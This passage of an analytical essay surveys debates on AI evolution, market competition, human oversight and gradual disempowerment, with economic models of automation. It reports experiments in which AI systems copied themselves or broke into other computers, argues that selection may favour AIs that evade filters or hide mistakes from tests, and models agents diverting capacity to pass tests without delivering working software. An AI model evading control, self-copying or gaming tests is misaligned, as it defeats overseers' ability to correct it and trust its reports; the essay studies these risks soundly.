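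Aggarwal's remark that agents move too fast for a human in the loop did not explain why a slow firm would lose customers. In the story, a slow firm loses customers because the customers are machines too, and they buy from whoever answers first. The story also suggests that the pressure could arrive late. A supplier that takes two hours loses little business while its rivals all take a day, but much more once most of them answer in seconds.

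The story is hypothetical, and it works only if delay is expensive. A steelmaker that orders ore weeks ahead gains almost nothing from getting a quote in two seconds instead of two hours, and would probably wait for a supplier that charged 1% less. Delay matters more in financial markets. Grey and Segerie point out that traders adopted fast algorithms before there were adequate circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and that this contributed to sudden crashes. A circuit breaker halts everyone at once, so no trader loses business to a rival because of it.

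Firms can also move a check to a time when it causes less delay. A sales manager could approve a price range in the morning, let an agent quote within it all day, and review a sample of the deals in the evening. So the need for speed mainly threatens approval before each action, and has little effect on later reviews or an off-switch.

### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a more cautious version of the evolutionary argument by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). *Evolvable AI* discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment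 and nobody sets the criteria.

Both kinds already exist in computers, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the paper. He describes Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without any human choosing among the programs. Tierra was a closed environment from which nothing could spread.

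The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has an AI model write a new version of it, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tasks and that scores on them largely determine which agents have descendants. He seems to be right about this case under the definitions both sides use.

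The paper's most worrying claim is that imperfect control can favour AI systems that evade it. If AI systems can copy themselves and people delete most of the copies, the survivors will tend to be the ones that are hard to find or delete, and their copies will inherit whatever helped them survive, just as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Suppose a filter catches 99% of a million copies. If the 10,000 that remain were simply lucky, the filter will do as well next time. But if some of them have a trait that hides them from it, and their descendants inherit that trait, the filter will do worse with every round. The researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute.

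An insurer's claims agent isn't in this position, because it doesn't copy itself; the insurer installs it and can replace it. But a milder version of the problem can arise even when people do the selecting. An insurer that tests ten agents and keeps those that pass will keep any that make no mistakes and any whose mistakes the test can't detect. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose software made engines run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. People wrote that software on purpose, but repeated testing could favour similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

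### Are AI systems wild animals or domestic ones?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich give the fullest reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this.

Boudry and Friederich borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook case, organisms inherit from a few parents, change in small steps, and face an environment that has no aims. AI development differs on all three points. Companies copy ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier products, and engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process, foreseeing some effects of a change and, above all, deciding which versions to keep.

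This makes AI more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Dogs therefore competed to reproduce as intensely as wild animals do, yet many of the resulting breeds are meek and obedient. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outbred its rivals.

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses a broad sense, which includes dog breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then uses a narrower sense, blind selection in the wild, to predict that AI will be selfish. I doubt the argument can withstand this objection in its original form, because what selection favours depends on who or what is selecting, and Lewontin's conditions don't specify that.

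They don't claim that domesticated AI systems are necessarily safe. Some breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for deadliness would be domesticating them too.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. In his appendix he argues that people mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so the distinction between artificial and natural selection makes little practical difference. He imagines military leaders who expect certain defeat unless they give AI weapons more autonomy. They may do so even though they see a 10% risk of losing control of those weapons. Foreseeing the danger doesn't protect anyone if the dangerous choice is still each side's best move. An insurer in a race to the bottom faces a milder version of this problem, since its managers may see where the race leads and still cut their reviews.

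Müller and his co-authors have a different worry about the comparison with animals. People bred cattle and crops for traits that don't affect how easy they are to control, such as the taste of milk, but are breeding AI for intelligence, which could affect this. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That shows skill alone doesn't make a program try to escape. But a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent that can send payments and write software has many more ways to cause trouble.

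*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication is not always a one-way process, although it often leaves organisms less able to thrive in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources.

### Aircraft, reactors and medicines

Market competition can produce results that nobody wanted, even if people make every decision. Boudry and Friederich take this possibility seriously and look at how other risky technologies developed under competition.

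Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The paper credits better engineering and regulation, but also passengers who care about safety and airlines that fear for their reputations. It cites Pan Am, which went bankrupt after the 1988 bombing of one of its aircraft over Lockerbie exposed failures in its security. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although some early critics had predicted that competing providers would let safety standards slip.

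These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety. They are weaker evidence that competition preserves safety, because governments regulate both industries heavily. Pan Am is also an unclear case, because it had been in financial trouble for years before Lockerbie. Hendrycks, who also uses aviation as an example, reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years and concludes that AI needs a regulator like the one that approves aircraft.

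The nuclear example may even support Hendrycks's argument. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think that excessive safety rules have held the industry back. If they are right, reactors became safer but lost ground to dirtier energy sources, partly because of those rules. A firm with expensive human checks could likewise lose ground to a competitor without them.

Grey and Segerie observe that drug companies compete hard but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can reject a drug, courts can award huge damages, and patients and doctors prefer medicines with a proven record. They think AI development lacks most of these protections. The economist Tyler Cowen also pointed to customers' choices in his reply to Hendrycks.

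Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. It has far more uses, so regulators have to anticipate more kinds of failure, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they don't think either difference favours selfish AI in particular. People bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and although they got some unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, their choices still shaped the result.

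### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry also sent PNAS a short commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. In *What Does AI Want?*, he describes it as a condensed version of his longer essay. The journal published a reply in July 2026. The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but disagree mainly about how close it is.

In the essay, Boudry argues that when many people select AI systems for different purposes, this still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops either, and having varied breeders makes it less likely that all systems will develop the same bad traits. He accepts that some users will select for addictiveness or hacking skill, but blames the resulting harm on those users. Labs retrain models that deceive people, so deception currently makes a model less likely to be kept. If self-copying AI does get loose, he expects a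 long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has permanently won.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) take a sharper tone in *Reply to Boudry*, writing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. They also argue that human breeding of AI can go wrong by itself, because as AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare, catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there.

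Those experiments matter because the domestication argument depends on people controlling reproduction. If AI systems can copy themselves, people have to maintain that control and can lose it. As Müller and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show evolution. They also don't show that market competition rewards self-copying. The appeal to caution is a reason to prepare for an ecosystem scenario, but it doesn't make one more likely.

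The point about rare failures applies to ordinary firms now. The manager with 3,000 clean claims faces this problem, and it doesn't require any AI system to escape or want anything.

In another letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) welcome the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. That seems right, since the two sides couldn't agree on how to classify the Darwin Gödel Machine.

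| Premise | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can meet Lewontin's conditions | Accepts | Accept, but think little follows | Accept for AI that can evolve |
| Market competition works like selection in the wild | Accepts, because competition dictates what people choose | Deny, because people choose with foresight | Treat breeding as different, but see a drift towards the wild |
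| Competition will favour selfish AI | Thinks it likely | Find no compelling case | See a risk, even under human breeding |
| AI that reproduces outside human control would be dangerous | Accepts | Accept | Accept |

### Firms, practices and AI systems

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three kinds of selection as one.

Selection among firms happens when insurers with fewer human checks grow and those with more shrink or close. Alchian, Friedman and Winter wrote about this kind of selection.

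Selection among practices happens when managers copy a way of working, such as reviewing only the claims that an AI agent flags. A practice can spread through an industry this way in a few years without any firm closing. Because managers sometimes copy the wrong thing, a practice's popularity is weak evidence that it is profitable.

Selection among AI systems happens when developers and customers keep some agents and drop others. Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI and the reply about domestication both concern this kind of selection. Hendrycks cites as evidence the shift from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that learn and that even their developers don't fully understand. Boudry counters that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they do what people intend. Both trends can be real, since developers may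 have given up transparency for performance and still made their products better behaved. Experimenters can also study this kind of selection directly by letting agents' instructions evolve in simulated markets.

The three can conflict. An agent that rarely interrupts its users with questions may sell better than one that often does, but an insurer that buys it may lose money on mistakes that the questions would have prevented. Customers can replace an agent within months, while an insurer can take years to fail, so the agent that asks fewer questions could become standard well before the losses reduce any company's market share.

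The claim about oversight depends on selection among firms or practices, not on AI being selfish. Insurers might therefore remove their human checks even if Boudry and Friederich are entirely right. Domestication could speed this up, because managers find it harder to justify paying someone to watch an agent that has followed instructions for two years.

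## The argument that customers and owners keep firms serving people, and its critics

Insurers could remove every human check and still serve people, because people hold the money. How well that money keeps insurers serving people would depend on what customers, owners and managers can do.

### Customers, owners and managers

Cowen argued in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), his reply to Hendrycks, that customers will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, just as users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some people might want a ruthless assistant, but he doubted that many would, since few look for ruthlessness when they hire an employee.

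Owners choose what to fund. An insurer's shareholders can replace its executives or sell their shares, and whoever owns its AI agents gets what the agents earn. Cowen added that owners can discipline an AI with a contract, as they do with employees they can't watch all day. Suppose a manager earns an insurer $10 million a year if she works hard and $7 million if she doesn't. If she pays the owners a fixed $6 million and keeps the rest, she loses $3 million by slacking, while the owners still get their $6 million. In theory this contract works perfectly for an agent that doesn't mind risk, and AIs may not mind it. An agent that dislikes risk needs a safer contract and will slack somewhat. If AIs did no useful work, people might stop investing in them.

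A contract requires an agent that wants the payment, and it isn't obvious what an AI system would accept as a salary. More computing power is one possibility.

Finally, managers want to keep control of their own firms. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies this to the heads of the leading AI companies and governments. Davidson asks why a few dozen people would compete so hard that they lost their own power if truthful AI advisers were warning them that this would happen. These leaders would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

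The argument is strong partly because either customers or owners can keep a firm serving people when the other group fails to. An owner who worries about the brand gives some protection to a household that never reads its insurance policy, and an insurer with inattentive shareholders still has to win customers.

### Work as the source of people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues agree that the economy mostly serves people today, but they think it does so because people work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. In their example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly to earn money, and the customer can afford it mainly because she works for pay too.

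If AI replaces human labour, most of that income stops. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn that too. In the simplified projection they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against their argument.

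They list four incentives to adopt AI:

- Competitive pressure. AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and resources.
- Scalability. Firms can copy AI systems, retrain them quickly and run them day and night.
- Governance gaps. Employers of people have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety, and pay social security contributions. AI systems have few equivalent costs.
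- Anticipatory disinvestment. People and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes AI more necessary.

Their prediction that firms with strict human oversight will fall behind is a claim about competitive pressure. They infer it from the speed and quality they expect of AI decisions, and name no company that has lost business because of such oversight. The claim is also limited to "strict" oversight, so it applies much better to an insurer that approves every payout by hand than to one that reviews a sample each evening.

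Anticipatory disinvestment could weaken human checks even at firms that keep them. An insurer that stops training adjusters will eventually have reviewers who have never settled a claim, and they will probably miss more of the AI agents' mistakes.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people receive all income today, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They would be twice as rich but receive 2% of all income. Almost all production would serve other ends, such as building vast computing infrastructure for goals that mean nothing to people.

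In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, while entertainment and other products of cheap computing become abundant. A household whose income doubles can afford less housing, food and heating if their prices triple.

Market discipline could still keep firms serving people if people's income fell only as a share of the total. Firms today serve countries with far less than 2% of the world's income because it is profitable. Whether people could live well on a small share depends mostly on the price of things in fixed supply, especially land.

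### Who gets the income when wages stop

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that someone still gets the income. If AI systems aren't paid, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AIs invest it for them.

He expects that even if AI systems were paid, competition would push their wages down towards the cost of running them. Whenever a system earned more than its computing cost, someone could profit by running another copy, and the extra copies would lower wages until the systems had nothing left to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

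In the comments on the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI risk, one critic replied that this argument would also prove that companies can't grow. Companies compete too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit.

His better argument is that competition gives nobody a reason to let an AI keep the money it earns. He writes that, as an owner, he could compete by letting his AIs earn as much as possible "with 0 oversight or need to check in with me".

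If he is right, the oversight claim could be entirely true even if the detachment claim is false. A woman might own an AI-only insurer and never look at its decisions. Its agents set the premiums, settle the claims and invest the reserves, and she spends the dividends on a house. No human checks the firm's work, yet the builders, who may be robots, still build the house she wants. Davidson sees nothing wrong with such a handover in itself, because he thinks people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI could decide better. The insurer's policyholders may be less comfortable with it, since she can't tell from her dividends whether the agents treat them fairly.

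Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital, so he thinks the more likely danger is that power becomes concentrated among a few people. Economic theory gives him some support. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth once automation is advanced enough, and the rest goes to the machines' owners. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel concluded that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, as Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) recounts.

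Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have food, clothing and every service, and it may not matter who owns the robots. This is plausible for goods that robots can make in any quantity, but not for land. It also assumes that robot owners will supply people who have little to pay with.

It may make little difference to a family without savings whether they lose their influence to AI systems or to a few thousand shareholders. In the second case, the economy would still respond to human wants, but only those of a few people. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, David McAllester (2026) compares purchases to votes on what the economy should produce, with rich people having more votes than poor people. He thinks market prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

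### What customers can't see, and what they come to want

Besides ignoring most externalities, customers can't punish what they don't notice, and a household can't easily tell whether an insurer's refusal was fair.

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics states that, under certain conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines how AI could break those conditions. A customer's agent may choose badly for her, firms may manipulate what she wants, and she may be unable to verify what she has bought. All three are familiar market failures, but the paper argues that advanced AI also puts the customer's autonomy at stake, because AI systems can affect how she forms and expresses her preferences.

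Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Davidson. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture forms much of what people want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence demand without having any money. His example was anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no economic power, that influence what some of the richest people in the world think.

Davidson answered that people would still own the AIs that produce the culture. He also expects addictive products to become less popular, because the people they harm will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. Another participant suggested that groups wanting to keep people in charge might need to fund only 1% of AI-generated content. If even a small budget can make content about as engaging as content can be, outspending these groups would achieve little.

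One defender of Kulveit's position pointed out that people already produce clickbait for profit. This answers the point about ownership well, because human ownership determines who profits from clickbait but doesn't make it any better for readers. It gives weaker support for detachment, because a firm that manipulates its customers still depends on their money and can lose them to a firm that manipulates them better or to one that doesn't manipulate them.

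### Firms that sell only to other firms

Many firms never sell anything to a household, so consumers can't discipline them directly. McAllester shows how consumers could still do so indirectly in an economy without any human workers or managers. Net production of a good $i$ is

$$x_i = \mathrm{Endow}_i + \sum_k z_k\,(\mathrm{Out}_{k,i} - \mathrm{In}_{k,i})$$

Here $\mathrm{Endow}_i$ is the natural supply, $z_k$ is the rate at which production process $k$ runs, and the bracket is the amount of the good the process makes minus the amount it uses up. The goal is to maximise $\sum_i p_i x_i$, the total value of goods at the prices people pay.

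Car engines that no consumer buys separately have a consumer price of zero. But under a theorem that goes back to the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, they have a "shadow price", which depends on how useful they are for making things people do buy. When no small change in production would raise total value, every process in use breaks even at shadow prices, and no unused process would make a profit.

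An engine factory therefore depends on the people who buy cars. Suppose instead that a chip factory sells chips to a data centre, which sells computing back to it. If the two use electricity that households would pay for and supply nothing that people want, at least one of them makes a loss at these prices and should close. Sales between firms aren't enough to make an economy independent of people.

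But the theorem assumes that human consumption is the economy's goal. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons in 2030 and soon do most of the world's producing and consuming. Industries in which robots serve robots then dominate the stock market. Shadow prices would work just as well in that economy, but they would reflect what robots buy. The scenario depends on robots owning money, and Davidson's question about why anyone would let them keep it applies here too.

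The LessWrong discussion raised a less dramatic possibility, in which AIs don't need to own anything. An AI-run company could spend everything it earns on more computing and call this investment, even if the computing mostly served the AI's own ends. Davidson found this interesting because it could both shift the economy towards what AIs prefer and avoid taxes. The owners would get no dividends, but investors often accept that for years from a company that seems to be growing.

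### Owners who can't see what their agents do

*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses legally recognised corporations that AI systems would run and people would own. It argues that human owners won't want to let an AI use the corporation's assets for its own whims. That is surely true of owners who know what the AI is doing, but it may not be true of owners who don't.

Cowen's main complaint in 2023 was that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) offers a formal model for cases where owners can't control what their agents do. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

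Each firm in the model gives an AI agent computing capacity $A$. The agent uses an amount $b$ for an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering working software, and the rest for useful work. It chooses $b$ to maximise

$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b) + f(b)$$

where $\Pi$ is the firm's profit and $f(b)$ is a score for apparent achievement that is worth nothing to the owner. $X$ is the capacity that all agents together divert from useful work, and $m(X)$ is the share of profits that owners can expect to keep.

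Prices indirectly discourage agents from diverting capacity. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers, so demand for workers falls, and so do wages. Lower wages and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. An agent that cares about profit as well as its score then has a reason to divert less.

But diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, such as a disruption that spreads between firms through shared systems. A common loss destroys part of everyone's output without affecting the agents' scores. As it becomes more likely, the expected return from useful work falls, so agents divert more.

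The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. The model's formula implies a chance of a common loss of about 14% in the best case and 99% in the worst. These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast, because the example assumes a loss that destroys 99% of output.

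Owners pursuing their own interests don't fix this, because each treats the common risk as given. One firm barely affects that risk, so in the basic version they all buy too much AI capacity. With two industries the result can reverse, because expanding AI in one can draw agents in the other back to useful work. Owners can also pay to verify what their agents do. When they all do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off.

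In the model, people receive all wages and dividends, as Davidson expects they will in the real economy. In the worst case, the agents still spend most of their capacity on tasks that no person wants, so human ownership is not enough to make an economy serve people. Prices also discipline the agents only because the agents give some weight to profit. An agent that pursued only its score would ignore prices.

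Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. That is mildly reassuring at best, since the estimates are guesses and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

### Owning shares without having much say

Kulveit thinks the reply about ownership mostly amounts to "everyone owns index funds" and "state taxes AIs". An index fund holds shares in many companies, but in a fast transition it may not include the new ones that end up with most of the wealth. On this point he cites Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which disputes the idea that humanity could stay in charge by living off its capital.

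Davidson answered that people could have AIs invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. A defender of Kulveit's position pointed out that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But as someone else replied, such restrictions limit AI systems at least as much as people. They better support the claim that wealth will concentrate among a few investors than the claim that people will lose it to AIs.

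Owners also need a state that enforces their property rights. Davidson saw nothing new in this, but losing property becomes more dangerous when wages disappear. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. Everyone who lived off capital would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension.

Davidson suggested that governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This would spread ownership widely, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would remain willing to do it. They argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than by its citizens' labour, has little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

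Even an owner whose property is safe may have little say over it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty. The monarch once had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but now has almost no control over either. A commenter objected that English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up what remained partly because they knew this history. By this argument, owners would also notice AI systems taking their power and fight back, which would look more like a sudden takeover than a gradual one.

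### Managers whom owners can overrule

A manager's wish to stay in charge protects human checks only if the owners share it. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, describes a hypothetical case in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AIs, and the share price plummets because the AIs had a far better strategy. The pressure to stop overruling the AIs comes from the owners, so the owners' influence over a firm can weaken that of its managers.

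If the AIs' strategy was better because it served customers better, the board's defeat is just market discipline. The defeat becomes a problem if the AIs pursue something that only roughly matches what people want. For example, an insurer's AIs might raise profits by making refused claims harder to appeal, and investors would reward this until enough customers found out.

Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't simply agree to slow down. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that leaders may knowingly accept a bad deal, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by their AI taking over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, because a leader who refuses may not keep enough power to matter later. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

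Davidson thinks such a deal makes sense only if the AI is misaligned, since otherwise a leader could hand over to an AI that represents her interests. Kulveit disagrees, as long as "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves. He expects trustworthy AI to perform much worse than the alternatives. If so, competition could stop people from using it even after someone works out how to build it.

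Davidson's attempt at the most convincing version of the argument produced a similar story. In it, people who want to compete have to use AIs that give them a tiny amount of value and keep more than 99% for their own ends. People come to believe that this is fine, and companies stop selling AIs that would tell them otherwise. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if AI does what its users and developers want.

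Much of this disagreement is about how much more it would cost firms to use agents that serve their owners and customers faithfully, which nobody has measured. If a faithful claims agent costs an insurer 2% more, most insurers can probably afford one and some will advertise it. If it costs twice as much as rival agents, an insurer that insists on one will need customers who stay despite higher premiums or shareholders who accept lower profits.

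## A model in which competing firms automate more than is good for them

Households can discipline firms only while they have money to spend, and most households earn that money by working for firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model what happens when many firms replace workers with AI at once. They conclude that competing firms automate so much that they reduce both their own profits and their workers' incomes, even if every manager foresees this.

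The model is relevant to the adoption claim because it shows how competition affects how much AI firms use. It is also relevant to the detachment claim, because people influence the economy partly through the incomes that these firms cut. It doesn't address the oversight claim, since it covers jobs and consumer demand and includes no human checks. It also doesn't address the delegation claim, since it treats AI only as a cheaper way to do a task.

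### Setting up the model

A number $N$ of identical firms make the same product. Each starts with $L$ tasks, one worker per task, and chooses the share $\alpha$ of tasks to hand to AI. The other quantities are:

- $w$, the wage for a task, and $c$, the cost of having AI do it. Automating a task saves $s = w - c$.
- $k$, the friction of fitting AI into the firm. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to integrate.
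- $\lambda$, the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' product.
- $\eta$, the share of a lost wage that a displaced worker recovers, for instance from a new job or benefits.
- $\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$, the sales that the firms together lose for each task they automate.

For example, let $w = 1$, $c = 0.3$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $k = 1$. Then $s = 0.7$ and $\ell = 0.35$. With a wage of $50,000, automating one task saves the firm $35,000, but the displaced worker spends $17,500 less on the products of all the firms.

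The firms produce equal amounts and sell at the same price, so they share total sales equally. Compared with a market where nobody automates, the profit of firm $i$ changes by

$$L\left(s\,\alpha_i - \frac{k}{2}\,\alpha_i^2 - \ell\,\bar\alpha\right)$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average automation rate of all the firms. The terms in the bracket are the firm's savings on wages, its integration costs and its share of the lost sales.

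One firm accounts for only $1/N$ of the average. If it automates one more task, it saves $s$, pays $k\alpha$ for integration and loses $\ell/N$ in sales. It stops when these balance, so $s - \ell/N - k\alpha = 0$ and

$$\alpha_{\text{firms}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

If the firms could choose one rate for everybody, they would count the whole loss $\ell$ and maximise their combined profit at

$$\alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

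The gap between the two rates is $\ell(1 - 1/N)/k$. These formulas hold as long as both rates lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the jointly best rate is 0.35, or 35% of tasks.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain, as % of the original wage bill | Workers' income, as % of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2% | 56% |
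| Unlimited | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With an unlimited number of firms, each firm saves 49% of its wage bill, but loses half of that saving through lower sales and spends the other half on integration. Workers lose half their income and owners gain nothing.

A monopolist also automates 35% of tasks, because AI is cheaper. With five firms, competition adds another 28 percentage points. So more than half of the automation in this example would happen without competitive pressure.

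### Why foresight doesn't help

Suppose the five firms have agreed to stop automating at 35%, and one considers going to 63%. After integration costs and its own share of the lost sales, it would gain 3.9% of its wage bill. Each of the other four would lose about 2%, or 7.8% between them. A firm gains the same amount from breaking the agreement whatever the others do, so every manager has a reason to break it. If all five do, each ends up 3.9% worse off than if they had kept it.

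A firm that refuses to automate does even worse. If four firms automate 63% of their tasks and the fifth automates none, the fifth loses sales worth 17.6% of its wage bill, although it has laid nobody off. It would have gained 2.2% by automating too. This supports one part of the adoption claim, that holding back is expensive.

The model does not support the claim that slow adopters lose market share. In BCG's story, the slow insurer loses customers to a cheaper rival. In the basic version of this model, a firm that holds back keeps its one-fifth share of sales, but every firm's sales shrink. Its rivals' choices also put no extra pressure on it to automate, because its best automation rate is 63% whether they automate everything or nothing.

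Davidson's hope that truthful AI advisers would hold leaders back fails in this model, because each leader would do better by ignoring an accurate warning. But the firms in the model choose only once, while Davidson imagined leaders who deal with each other repeatedly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that repetition wouldn't help much, because firms can't easily see how far their rivals have automated or undo their own automation. That seems right for thousands of employers, but less so for the heads of the leading AI companies.

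Something similar has already happened in hiring. AI has made it much easier to apply for a job, so each applicant has a reason to send more applications. Many firms now report receiving several times as many as in previous years, according to *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses this as an example of how AI agents can be worth using for each person and still leave a market working badly.

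### Competition, customers and monopoly

Competition normally serves consumers because a customer who gets a bad deal can go to another firm, but she has to know which firm let her down. When an adjuster loses her job, she spends less at every shop she uses, so the loss falls mostly on firms that never employed her. Her old employer bears only a small part of it, and that part shrinks as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would automate only up to the rate that is best for firms as a group.

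This is a poor argument for monopolies because the basic version of the model fixes each firm's output. The monopolist therefore can't produce less and charge more, which is how monopolies usually do harm.

It would also have to be an enormous company. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the firms in the example receive half of everything their workers earn. If households instead spent 2% of their income on home insurance, the lost sales per task would fall to 0.014, and even a monopoly insurer would automate 68.6% of its tasks, because nearly all the spending it destroyed would have gone to other industries. Real monopolies are therefore unlikely to avoid the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them, and conclude that a single-industry model understates the problem.

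The model also expresses the damage in money. In the basic version, firms produce as much as before but sell it at lower prices because their customers have less to spend. People who keep their income can therefore buy more than before, but the table's figures for profits and workers' income don't include this gain.

### Why "better" AI widens the gap

AI can improve by getting cheaper or by producing more per task, and the two have different effects. Cheaper AI raises the automation rate that firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly by the same amount, so the gap between the two rates doesn't change.

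Higher output gives firms another reason to automate. If an AI system completes 20% more work than the person it replaces, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and takes a larger share of total spending. But customers have no more money than before, so when every firm does this, the shares stay equal and the price drops. The jointly best rate of automation doesn't change. In the five-firm example, if buyers other than the workers also spend an amount equal to the original wage bill, the firms would automate about 80% of tasks instead of 63%, while the jointly best rate would still be 35%.

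Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI gives firms an incentive to move further from the rate of automation that would maximise their profits. They don't conclude that it makes people poorer overall, since lower prices mean that each dollar buys more.

### Why they favour a tax on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several policies by asking whether each one changes a firm's reward for automating one more task. Their formulas give these results for the example with five firms:

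| Policy | Rate that firms choose | Jointly best rate |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income paid from general revenue | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
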